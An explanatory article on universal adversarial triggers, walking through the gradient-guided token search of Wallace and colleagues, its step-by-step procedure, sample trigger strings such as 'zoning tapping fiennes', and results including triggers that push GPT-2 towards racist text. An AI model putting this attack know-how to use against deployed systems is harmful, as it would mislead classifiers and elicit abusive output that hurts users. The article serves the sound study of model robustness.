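# Universal adversarial triggers: the 2019 attack on language models by Wallace and colleagues

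## From one perturbation for all images to one phrase for all texts

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a language model towards an output of an attacker's choosing, whatever text it accompanies. Tokens are the words, parts of words or single characters that a model reads as units. Eric Wallace, Shi Feng, Nikhil Kandpal, Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh introduced the term in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). One of their triggers is "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those three words to the front of positive film reviews made a model classify most of them as negative, although it had classified 86% of them correctly before. Wallace and colleagues presented the work in Hong Kong in November 2019 at EMNLP-IJCNLP, a conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.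 They claimed that a search could find such sequences for classifiers, question-answering models and text generators, and that one sequence would work on every input in a dataset, though in practice it works on a large share of inputs rather than all of them.

Triggers are a kind of adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts work from 2004 on the simple classifiers in spam filters among the early cases. In 2013 two groups independently found such inputs by following gradients. A model's loss measures how far its output is from a target, and a gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the input changes. An attacker with white-box access can see a model's parameters and gradients, while one with black-box access can at most send queries and look at the answers.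 A targeted attack aims at one wrong output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error.

### One pattern for most images

Early attacks on neural networks worked on one input at a time, and each new image meant a new computation with full knowledge of the model. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single pattern of small pixel changes could fool an image classifier on most images. (Their paper appeared at a computer vision conference in 2017, the date that later work usually gives.) They looked for a pattern $v$ that meets two conditions:

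$$\|v\|_p \le \xi$$

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\left(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $x$ is an image drawn from the distribution $\mu$ of natural images, and $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it. The first condition limits the size of the pattern. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any pixel value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed a change of up to 10 in images whose largest values average about 250. The second condition requires the pattern to change the label on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images. An image counts as fooled whenever its label changes, even if the original label was wrong.

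The search for $v$ starts from a pattern of zeros and loops over a sample of images. At each image, it adds the current pattern and checks whether the classifier's label changes. If the label stays the same, the search computes the smallest further push that takes the image across the decision boundary, where the classifier switches labels, and adds that push to $v$. If $v$ now exceeds the size limit, the search replaces it with the nearest pattern within the limit. A push for one image can undo the effect on another, so the search makes several passes over the sample, stopping once the pattern fools a large enough share of the images.

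Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from a sample of 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 new ones. The pattern for the network VGG-F changed the label on 93.7% of the new images. The rate was 84.0% for ResNet-152, a much deeper network, and 77.8% for the least affected of the six networks. Even with a sample of 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, the pattern for GoogLeNet changed the label on more than 30% of new images.

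The patterns also worked on networks other than the ones they were computed on. The pattern for VGG-19, one of those that transferred best, fooled every other tested network on at least 53% of images. GoogLeNet's pattern fooled none of the other five on more than 46.2%, and the rate fell to 39.2% on VGG-16.

One perturbation can fool a network on many images because the decision boundary runs in similar directions around very different images. Random noise of the same overall size fooled the network CaffeNet on only 10% of images, against 85% for the universal perturbation, so size alone cannot be the reason. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest way across the boundary for each of many images and found that these directions lay mostly within a small subspace, a limited set of directions out of the enormous number available. A random perturbation from that subspace fooled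 the network on nearly 38% of new images.

These networks are now outdated, but the attack is still being used on newer models. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 other methods had raised the rates to 97.4% on VGG-16 and 90.2% on ResNet-152. *LAMP* (2026) applies universal image patterns to multimodal language models, which process both images and text, and reports attack success rates of about 73% in one set of tests on image captioning and visual question answering.

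### The trigger objective

Wallace and colleagues call triggers "a new form of universal adversarial perturbation". An ordinary targeted attack on text starts from one input $t$ and looks for added tokens $a$ that make the model $f$ give the target output $y$ when they stand before or after $t$. The universal version asks the same tokens to do this for a whole dataset:

$$\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[\,L\big(y,\, f(a \oplus t)\big)\,\big]$$

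The attacker looks for the token sequence of a given length that has the lowest expected loss for the target output over inputs from the distribution $D$. The loss $L$ measures distance from the attacker's target, not from the right answer, so the attacker wants it low. The sign $\oplus$ means combining the trigger with the input. The expectation makes the attack universal, because a word that completely flips the prediction for one review and leaves the rest unchanged can have a higher expected loss than a word that partly shifts the predictions for all of them. Averaging over every possible input is impossible, so the search uses batches of examples. Wallace and colleagues then tested the triggers on examples that the search had not used.

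The attacker limits how much a trigger may disturb the text by fixing its number of tokens beforehand, since the formula has no term for this. Longer triggers work better but are more conspicuous.

An attacker has to compute a universal trigger only once, before the attack. Finding it takes white-box access to some model, but one person can run the search and publish the string, and anyone can then paste it into a text. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) had made the same point about images in *Adversarial Patch*. They designed a sticker that made a classifier label any scene containing it as a toaster, and they noted that other attackers could download and print it. A trigger may also work on models other than the one it was found on, in which case the attacker doesn't need white-box access to the target.

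Universality is also useful for understanding a model. When an alteration made for a single sentence causes an error, the error may depend on how the alteration interacts with that sentence. A phrase that causes the same error across thousands of unrelated sentences suggests that the model links certain words to certain outputs almost regardless of context. The paper's title mentions both uses, attacking and analysing.

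### What changes between pixels and words

The most basic difference between images and text is that pixel values are, for practical purposes, continuous, while tokens are discrete. An image with slightly more red in one corner is still a valid image, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Language models represent each token as a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and gradients exist for those vectors. But a small step away from one word's embedding nearly always ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any word. An attack on text therefore needs a way to use the gradient to choose real tokens.

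The image pattern changes every pixel a little, whereas a trigger leaves the original text intact and adds words next to it. This means the same trigger can be used on texts of different lengths, while the images a classifier takes in are all the same size. Triggers are easier to notice, however. A change of 10 on a scale of 255 is very hard to see, but anyone who reads a review that starts with "zoning tapping fiennes" will notice it. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of the early universal attacks on text, and Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, describe the sequences as often ungrammatical and easy to tell from natural text. According to *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), an attack that inserts one uniform word into different sentences "remains perceptible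 to human readers".

The visibility of a trigger matters less when nobody reads the input. Brown and colleagues argued that many systems process their inputs with no person checking each one, so an attacker may accept a more visible attack if it is stronger. The same applies to a filter that sorts comments or a program that pulls answers from web pages. Unlike faint pixel noise, however, visible words can change the right answer. If an attacker puts "amazing" in front of a hostile review and the model calls the result positive, it is not clear that the model has made a mistake. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues kept sentiment words out of their sentiment triggers.

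The attacks also differ in what counts as success. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues accepted any change of label. Most of the fooled images received one of a few "dominant" labels, but nobody had chosen those labels in advance. The trigger objective includes the attacker's target. With only two labels, this difference nearly disappears, because the only possible error on a positive review is to call it negative. It matters much more when the output is a stretch of text and the attacker wants one specific answer out of many.

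Brown and colleagues' sticker resembles a trigger more closely than the faint pixel pattern does, both in visibility and in the choice of target. They trained it to maximise the expected log-probability of a chosen label over many images, positions and rotations. The trigger objective for a classifier is the same, except that it uses tokens instead of pixels and omits the positions and rotations. Wallace and colleagues cite both image papers when they explain why universal attacks are worse than ordinary ones.

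### Who brought the idea to text

Universal attacks on text models existed before 2019. Wallace and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ribeiro and colleagues, whose rules rewrite a sentence into a paraphrase that changes a model's answer. Each rule applies only to sentences containing the wording it rewrites. In January 2019, *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* (Li, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) described lists of small spelling changes, such as swapping two given letters wherever they occur together. Li and colleagues found these lists by evolutionary search, without access to gradients. With at most five edits per text, the best list made one film-review classifier err on 38.67% of samples and a second classifier on a little over 20%. The list is the same for every text, but the edits depend on which letters the text contains.

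*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, a 2019 conference paper by Behjati and three colleagues, is a much closer precedent. Two of the four, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, had helped invent the image method. The four looked for a fixed sequence of words to insert into any input, and they wrote down both an untargeted and a targeted objective. The targeted objective is the same as the trigger objective except in notation, so the central formula of the trigger paper was not new, at least for classifiers.

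Behjati and colleagues' experiments were narrower than their formula. All the models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads text one word after another. On a set of news articles in four categories, adding the single word "abandonware" to the start of each article cut one model's accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%, and three words brought it close to the 25% that guessing would give. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about five points, so the drop depended on which words were added. A single word was less effective against two other LSTM designs, which kept an accuracy of about 88% or 89% and collapsed only when three words were used.

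Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, stayed closer to the image method. Their paper appeared in October 2019, after the August preprint on triggers, and cites Behjati and colleagues but not Wallace and colleagues. They added the same small vector, bounded in size, to the embedding of every token in the input. At the largest size they tried, this cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model of the time, from 92.9% to 58.5% on film reviews, while a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. The result reveals something about the model's geometry, but an attacker could not type the vector and would need access to the model's internals to add it. When Gao and Oates turned their perturbations back into text, they replaced a word in each sentence, and the replacement varied between sentences, so this did not produce a single phrase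 that attackers could share.

Behjati and colleagues therefore deserve credit for the first universal word sequence against a text classifier. Wallace and colleagues call that paper parallel work and claim three advances over it: a stronger search, a wider range of models and tasks, and a study of why the attacks succeed. Part of the evidence for the stronger search is its speed. Behjati and colleagues took a step along the gradient and then jumped to the nearest real word. Wallace and colleagues tried a similar procedure and found that their own, based on an earlier attack called HotFlip, converged faster.

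The wider range of tasks matters more, because it showed that a fixed phrase could steer the text a model selected or wrote, and not only which category it picked. In reading comprehension, the model answers a question by selecting a span of a passage, and in text generation it writes freely. Behjati and colleagues had noticed that words from science and technology were the best at fooling their news classifier, and suggested that this was probably because other kinds of news rarely contain them. Wallace and colleagues went further and tested that kind of explanation by measuring how closely their trigger words matched accidental links between words and labels in the training data.

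## How the search finds a trigger

The trigger objective specifies the best token sequence but not how to find it. A vocabulary of 40,000 words allows 64 trillion three-word sequences, far too many to try. Wallace and colleagues based their search on a shortcut from HotFlip, an attack that alters one text at a time.

### Estimating every swap at once

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked classifiers that read text character by character. In a news item about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched one classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. To find such a swap by brute force, an attacker would have to run the classifier once for every possible character in every position. HotFlip avoids nearly all of those runs by estimating the effect of each swap.

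The model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in that character's place. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ moves the 1 from one place to the other. If $J$ is the loss on the correct label and $x$ is the one-hot vector at that position, the swap changes the loss by roughly

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{a}}$$

One forward pass computes the model's output and loss, and one backward pass computes these derivatives for every character in every position. The attacker picks the swap with the largest estimated rise in loss. To combine several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the best altered texts at each step instead of just one. With a beam of ten, and changing up to 10% of the characters, they fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when they counted only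 high-confidence errors.

People can usually read past a misspelling, but swapping a word may change what a sentence means. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, the model should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore strictly limited the swaps in their word-level attack. The new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one and have a similar embedding (a cosine similarity above 0.8). It could not be another form of the old word, and very common words such as "the" could not be replaced. Under these rules, one or two swaps produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

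### Adding words instead of swapping them

Adding words leaves the original sentence intact, so the right answer usually stays the same. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked reading-comprehension models by adding a distracting sentence to the end of the passage. They required only that the sentence not contradict the right answer.

One of their attacks, AddAny, didn't even require grammatical text. It chose ten words by trial and error, without gradients. At each position, it tried 20 random common words along with the words of the question, and kept whichever word lowered the model's expected score most. Across four models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, fell from 75.7% to 6.7%. But AddAny had to start again for every question, and each question could require running the model thousands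 of times.

The attacker puts placeholder words in front of the text, and the search uses HotFlip's estimate to choose replacements for them, leaving the text unchanged. The placeholders have no meaning to preserve, so the search can drop HotFlip's similarity rules and choose from nearly the whole vocabulary. It also lowers the loss on the attacker's target, whereas HotFlip raises the loss on the correct label.

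### The search, step by step

For a three-word trigger that turns positive reviews negative, the search of Wallace and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Fix the length at three words and start from "the the the".
2. Attach this trigger to the front of every review in a batch of positive reviews.
3. Run the model, and compute the loss for the target label "negative".
4. Run the backward pass, and average over the batch the gradient at each trigger word's embedding.
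5. For each position, score every word in the vocabulary by its estimated effect on the loss, and keep the $k$ words with the lowest scores.
6. Starting at the leftmost position, put each of those $k$ words into the trigger and run the model to find the true loss on the batch. Keep the best version, or the best few with beam search, and move one position to the right.
7. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

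The score in step 5 is the dot product of two vectors. If $e$ is the embedding of the current word and $e'$ that of a possible replacement, then

$$\text{score}(e') = (e' - e)\cdot \nabla_{e} L$$

The search estimates how much replacing one word with another would change the loss. It subtracts the old word's embedding from the new word's, multiplies the result by the averaged gradient coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. A negative total predicts a lower loss.

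Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers each, that the current word lay at (0.2, 0.1), and that the averaged gradient was (0.5, -1.0). For candidate A, at (-0.4, 0.6), the step is (-0.6, 0.5), and the score is (-0.6 × 0.5) + (0.5 × -1.0) = -0.80. The same sum for two other candidates gives these results:

| Candidate | Embedding | Step from the current word | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
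| A | (-0.4, 0.6) | (-0.6, 0.5) | -0.80 |
| B | (0.9, -0.3) | (0.7, -0.4) | 0.75 |
| C | (0.1, 0.9) | (-0.1, 0.8) | -0.85 |

With $k=2$, the search discards B and tests A and C on the model. C has the slightly better score, but the gradient is only the slope at the current word, and the slope may change between that word and the candidate. Suppose the loss curves upwards, so that the true change equals the estimate plus the square of the step's second coordinate. C would then lower the loss by 0.21 and A by 0.55, so the search would choose A after testing both, though it would have chosen C from the estimates alone.

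For a vocabulary of 40,000 words, trying every word in each of three positions would take 120,000 runs of the model on the batch. With $k=20$ and no beam, the search needs one forward pass, one backward pass and 60 test runs. Scoring the vocabulary adds little computation, because it takes one dot product per word. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used the same score to attack translation models. They found that computing it takes no more computation than the final step of a forward pass, which rates every possible next word.

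### How far to trust the estimate

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, point out that such scores assume that the loss is roughly linear around the current input and that the other tokens stay fixed while one changes. They think that in most cases neither assumption holds, although searches usually succeed anyway. The second assumption is particularly doubtful for triggers, because the best first word may depend on which word ends up third.

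Distance explains much of the error in the first assumption. A linear estimate is most accurate close to the point where the attacker computed the gradient, but the embeddings of two words can be far apart. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by scoring only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token in its search for glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically. Michel and colleagues allowed only the ten nearest neighbours, partly for the same reason and partly to preserve meaning. Wallace and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary and relied on testing the candidates.

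Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured how much such testing helps in an attack on a detector of toxic comments. HotFlip with a beam of ten needed an average of 4.5 character swaps to change the detector's classification. When Gil and colleagues used the gradient only to narrow down the options and then ran the model on many of those that remained, the average fell to 3.2 swaps, but each attack took nearly three times as long.

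In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used the same kind of estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. Tokens near the top of that list were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than tokens near the bottom, but when they did, the improvement was often much larger. Many useful tokens outside the list ranked poorly, especially punctuation and formatting tokens. Because the estimate is so noisy, an attacker gains by testing many candidates. When Wallace and colleagues varied $k$ for a five-word sentiment trigger, they likewise found that testing more candidates greatly improved the attack.

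### One search, three losses

Only the loss changes from task to task. For classifiers, it is the cross-entropy of the target label, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. This loss is 2.30 when $p$ is 10% and 0.11 when $p$ is 90%.

A reading-comprehension model outputs two sets of probabilities, one for where the answer starts in the passage and one for where it ends. Wallace and colleagues wrote the answer they wanted into the trigger itself and kept it fixed while the search changed the words around it. If the target answer runs from position $s$ to position $r$, the loss is

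$$L = -\log p_{\text{start}}(s) - \log p_{\text{end}}(r)$$

They optimised one trigger for each type of question, such as "who" or "when", over many passages and questions of that type.

Text generation needs a looser target. A good language model continues the user's text grammatically, so no trigger can make it write one specific sentence after every possible input. Wallace and colleagues aimed instead for a kind of content, racist text, from GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. For a target text $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, a trigger $a$ and a user's input $t$, the loss is the average over targets and inputs of

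$$\sum_{i} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid a, t, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\big)$$

Each term falls as the model gives the next target token a higher probability, so minimising the sum makes the target texts more likely. This loss gives more weight than cross-entropy to raising probabilities that are already high. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 10% lowers cross-entropy by 2.30 but this loss by only 0.10, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers cross-entropy by 0.10 and this loss by 2.30. Michel and colleagues had earlier maximised the same sum over the words of the correct translation to make those words less likely.

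Wallace and colleagues first used racist and non-racist tweets for the targets and the user inputs. They then found that thirty handwritten racist statements, averaging about ten tokens, gave similar results without any user inputs. This simpler version drops $t$ from the formula, so the search never tests the trigger next to a user's text. Such a trigger may still work across many inputs, but the search does not optimise for that.

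### Characters and parts of words

The score in step 5 requires a fixed table of embeddings. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has no such table for words because it computes each word's vector from the surrounding sentence. But it builds those vectors from characters, whose embeddings don't depend on context. Wallace and colleagues therefore searched over characters when they attacked a sentiment classifier based on ELMo, starting from "aaaa". They allowed only the 94 visible ASCII characters, which kept the search from inserting the special symbols that mark where a word begins and ends.

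GPT-2 reads sub-word tokens, which raises another difficulty. The search might put the token "th" next to the token "em", but an attacker can only send text, and the model may read "them" as one token instead of two. The model would then receive a different sequence from the one the search had scored. To avoid this, Wallace and colleagues turned the trigger back into text after each replacement and split it into tokens again. The problem rarely affected the optimisation because their sub-word triggers were short, usually three to six tokens.

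### Which parts of the search mattered

The settings varied by task. In the table below, SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Task | What the search chose | Candidates tested per position ($k$) | Beam size |
|---|---|---|---|
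| Sentiment, word-based model | three words | 20 | 1 |
| Sentiment, ELMo-based model | four characters | 20 | 3 |
| Inference (SNLI) | one word | 40 | 1 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | the words around a fixed answer | 20 | 5 |
| Text generation (GPT-2) | six sub-word tokens | 100 | 1 |

With a beam size of 1, the search keeps only the best version of the trigger after each step. Keeping more versions brought little or no improvement on classification, but it helped considerably on SQuAD, where Wallace and colleagues tested different beam sizes for a trigger aimed at "who" questions. One plausible reason is that question-answering triggers were longer and had to make the fixed answer look like a natural choice, so their words depended more on one another. A larger beam can keep a word that looks second-best until a later word makes it useful.

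The starting point mattered little. Wallace and colleagues also tried starting from the token nearest the average of all embeddings and found similar results. Several random starts ended at about the same loss, which suggests that many different triggers work about equally well.

Projected gradient descent, the method Behjati and colleagues used, converged more slowly. It takes a step against the gradient and then moves to the nearest real token. This can stall, as the two-number example shows. A step one tenth the length of the gradient moves the current word from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.15, 0.2), but the nearest embedding is still the current word's, so the trigger doesn't change. The linear score avoids this because it compares all the real words directly, however far away they are.

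Wallace and colleagues kept $k$ and the beam size small because they had few GPUs. They suspected that larger values would produce stronger triggers, so their 2019 results may understate what the method could do.

### From attacks to prompts

Nothing in the search requires the target to be a wrong answer. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, whose authors include Wallace and Singh, used it to find out what language models already know. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in a blank in a text. The prompt consisted of the input, a few trigger tokens and the blank, and the search chose tokens that made the correct word in the blank more likely. As in the trigger search, they ranked tokens by gradient and ran the model on the top $k$, here using a separate batch of data for the second step. (Wu and colleagues describe testing several candidates as AutoPrompt's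 improvement on HotFlip, but the 2019 trigger search already did this.)

The resulting prompts were as odd as the triggers. For film reviews, the best one for RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With this prompt and no further training, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt and 34.1% with the best earlier method that used a single prompt. Shin and colleagues kept proper nouns and any answers in the training data out of the prompts to prevent the search from just inserting common answers.

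These scores put a lower limit on how much knowledge is stored in a model, since a better prompt might draw out more. But some of the gain may come from the labelled examples used in the search rather than from the stored knowledge. Shin and colleagues found that when one answer was much more common than the others, their prompts often just made that answer more likely. They also said the method was sometimes brittle, because it makes greedy choices in a huge space of phrases. In 2023 Zou and colleagues adapted this gradient-guided search to chat models with safety training and called their method Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

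## What the triggers did, and why they worked

Wallace and colleagues ran the search on sentiment analysis, inference, question answering and text generation. Every model they attacked dates from 2019 or earlier, and most were small networks built for a single job, so the percentages apply to an older generation of systems. The reasons a few words could do so much damage are of more lasting interest, and they differ by task.

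### Sentiment: nonsense in front of film reviews

The sentiment models classified film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The main target was an LSTM that looks up a fixed vector for each word. The search excluded sentiment words and returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, but with diminishing returns. One word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

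The ELMo-based classifier was harder to attack. One made-up four-character word, "u^{b", lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" had about the same effect on negative ones.

Wallace and colleagues analysed the triggers for inference and question answering but not those for sentiment, so it is unclear why these particular strings worked. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, counted words in the SST training data and found that "comedy" was among the three most frequent in positive sentences, after excluding very common words. The model may have learned that comedies get good reviews. There is no obvious explanation of this kind for "zoning", and "u^{b" almost certainly never occurs in a film review, so a link between that word and a label can't be the cause.

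Arockiaraj and colleagues also reran the search with the 2019 code but allowed sentiment words. The search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. This attack is stronger but much less interesting, because a review that opens with insults really is more negative. Their hand-picked trigger "bad bad bad" left accuracy at 37.8%. The 2019 nonsense phrase lowered accuracy more than these three plain insults did, although the two figures come from separately trained models.

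Newer architectures were also vulnerable. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) attacked DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Five tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten cut it to 0.4%. They don't say whether they barred sentiment words from the triggers, so these figures may not be comparable with the 2019 results.

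### Inference: one word and the habits of crowd workers

Each SNLI example has two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of the hypothesis. They searched for this word using the averaged gradients of two models: Decomposable Attention (DA), which matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order, and ESIM, which reads the sentences with LSTMs.

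DA normally labelled 89.46% of entailment examples correctly. With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, it labelled only 0.15% correctly and called 99.43% contradictions. With "championship" instead, it called 98.40% of the entailment examples neutral. Neutral examples were nearly as vulnerable. Adding "nobody" cut ESIM's accuracy on them from 84.62% to 0.53%, and DA's from 79.71% to 8.45%. Contradiction examples were much less vulnerable. The five most effective words lowered accuracy on them by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 18 for DA.

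Part of the explanation is how people made the dataset. Crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that the workers took shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they negated it or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Many captions described dogs, which probably explains why "cat" became a sign of contradiction. For entailment, the workers replaced "dog" with "animal", and for neutral, they added a purpose or an adjective that the caption didn't support. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and so couldn't do the actual task, picked the right label for 67% of the test set, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

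These dataset artifacts remain because the data are the same. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 SNLI training hypotheses containing "nobody is", all labeled contradiction. ELECTRA-Small, a later model, scored 61.6% when given only the hypothesis.

To find out whether triggers exploit such links, Wallace and colleagues borrowed a measure from Gururangan and colleagues, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

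$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The numerator is how often word $w$ and label $c$ occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A word that is equally common under every label has a PMI of zero. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs only in contradictions has a PMI of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. A rare word could reach that value by chance, so both teams added 100 to every count. A word that occurs only in contradictions then has a PMI of about 0.02 if it occurs three times, because its counts become 103, 100 and 100, but still about 1.00 if it occurs 1,800 times.

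Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI this way and checked where their triggers fell. The ten words they list for contradiction were all above the 97th percentile for that label, with "nobody" at the very top. Eight of the ten for neutral were above the 98th. The match was looser for entailment, where only five of ten passed the 95th percentile and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd, but triggers aimed at entailment mostly failed anyway.

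A ranking only shows a correlation, so Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, putting words with high PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell to 1.45% with "tv", 2.26% with "no" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker with the training data could have found these words by counting, without access to the model. This is the paper's best evidence that artifacts cause the failure.

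#### Why contradictions held up

Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models had a second shortcut, predicting entailment when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. This shortcut helps in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger can't exploit it, because the words the trigger would need to repeat are different in every example.

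*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) provides independent evidence for the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues built test pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", which share nearly all their words although the first doesn't entail the second. DA and ESIM labelled almost all such pairs as entailment. The researchers had trained both models on MultiNLI, a related dataset with more varied texts, where 2,158 training examples support the shortcut and only 261 contradict it.

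Overlap explains why triggers rarely push an example towards entailment, but not why they so rarely push a contradiction towards neutral. "Championship" made DA label nearly all entailment examples neutral, but even the most effective of the listed words did this to only 36% of contradictions. Arockiaraj and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their rerun. The strongest word they found cut accuracy on contradictions from 79.5% to 59.5%, while several words cut accuracy on entailment examples to almost zero.

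#### Did the right answer change?

"Nobody" is an awkward example of this attack. If the caption describes a dog in a field and the hypothesis becomes "nobody an animal is outside", a reader could reasonably take the hypothesis as a clumsy denial, and the model would then be right to answer "contradiction".

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, pressed this objection and measured how much it matters. They attacked a RoBERTa-based fact-checking model that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They listed the top three one-word triggers for each of the six possible label changes, and 8 of the 18 entries were negations such as "nothing" and "neither". The model's F1 score on supported claims, which combines precision and recall, was 0.938 without a trigger. It fell to an average of 0.060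 with the ten triggers that were best at making the model call these claims refuted.

Atanasova and colleagues then changed the search to also favor triggers that kept the claim close to its original meaning, as measured by a second model. The average score for the same label change was now 0.702, so the attack had lost most of its power. Even this average overstates how well meaning-preserving triggers worked, because the strongest trigger was "never" (0.048), a negation that the second model failed to catch. The next strongest, "every", left a score of 0.637. Much of the original attack's success on fact-checking therefore came from changing what the claims meant.

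The objection also applies to some SNLI triggers that aren't negations. Putting "sad" in front of a hypothesis adds a detail that the premise doesn't mention, so neutral may be the right label. But adding "tv" doesn't seem to make "an animal is outside" false, and it lowered accuracy almost as much as "nobody" did. The SNLI models did have the weakness that Wallace and colleagues described, even if the headline figure of 99.43% is a poor measure of it.

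### Question answering: an answer of the right type

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues targeted BiDAF, a 2017 reading-comprehension model. They chose one false answer for each type of question: "to kill american people" for "why", "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". They placed the trigger, which contained the false answer, at the start of every paragraph. An attack counted as successful only if BiDAF selected exactly that answer. The objection that a trigger may change the correct label is weak here, because the paragraph still contains the true answer and no careful reader would prefer the planted one.

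The table gives success rates in per cent for the triggers and for several variations on them.

| Question type | Number of questions | False answer alone | Full trigger | Same trigger, new answer | Answer among high-PMI words | Full trigger, one-word question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 96.0 |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8 | 48.3 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 100 |
| When | 713 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 29.1 | 100 |
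| Where | 478 | 16.9 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 19.9 | 100 |

The false answer alone had some effect, especially on "when" questions, where any date looks like a possible answer. Most of the remaining effect came from the surrounding words, which also worked with answers that weren't used in the search. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "donald trump" with "jeff dean" and "to kill american people" with "bomb in the classroom", leaving the other words unchanged, the success rate stayed above 40%. An attacker could therefore use the trigger as a template and fill in a new answer without another search.

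Artifacts of the SNLI kind explain only part of this. Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find which words tend to occur within four words of the true answer to each type of question. "Because" ranked first among words that come before the answer to a "why" question, and it is in the "why" trigger. But that trigger also contains "how", which never occurs in that position. They then surrounded the false answers with words drawn at random from the ten with the highest PMI, and kept the best of twenty attempts for each question type. The result was clearly better than the false answer alone only for "who" questions. Twenty random draws are a weak search, so a better choice of high-PMI words might have achieved more, but word association was clearly not enough on its own, whereas it had been for SNLI.

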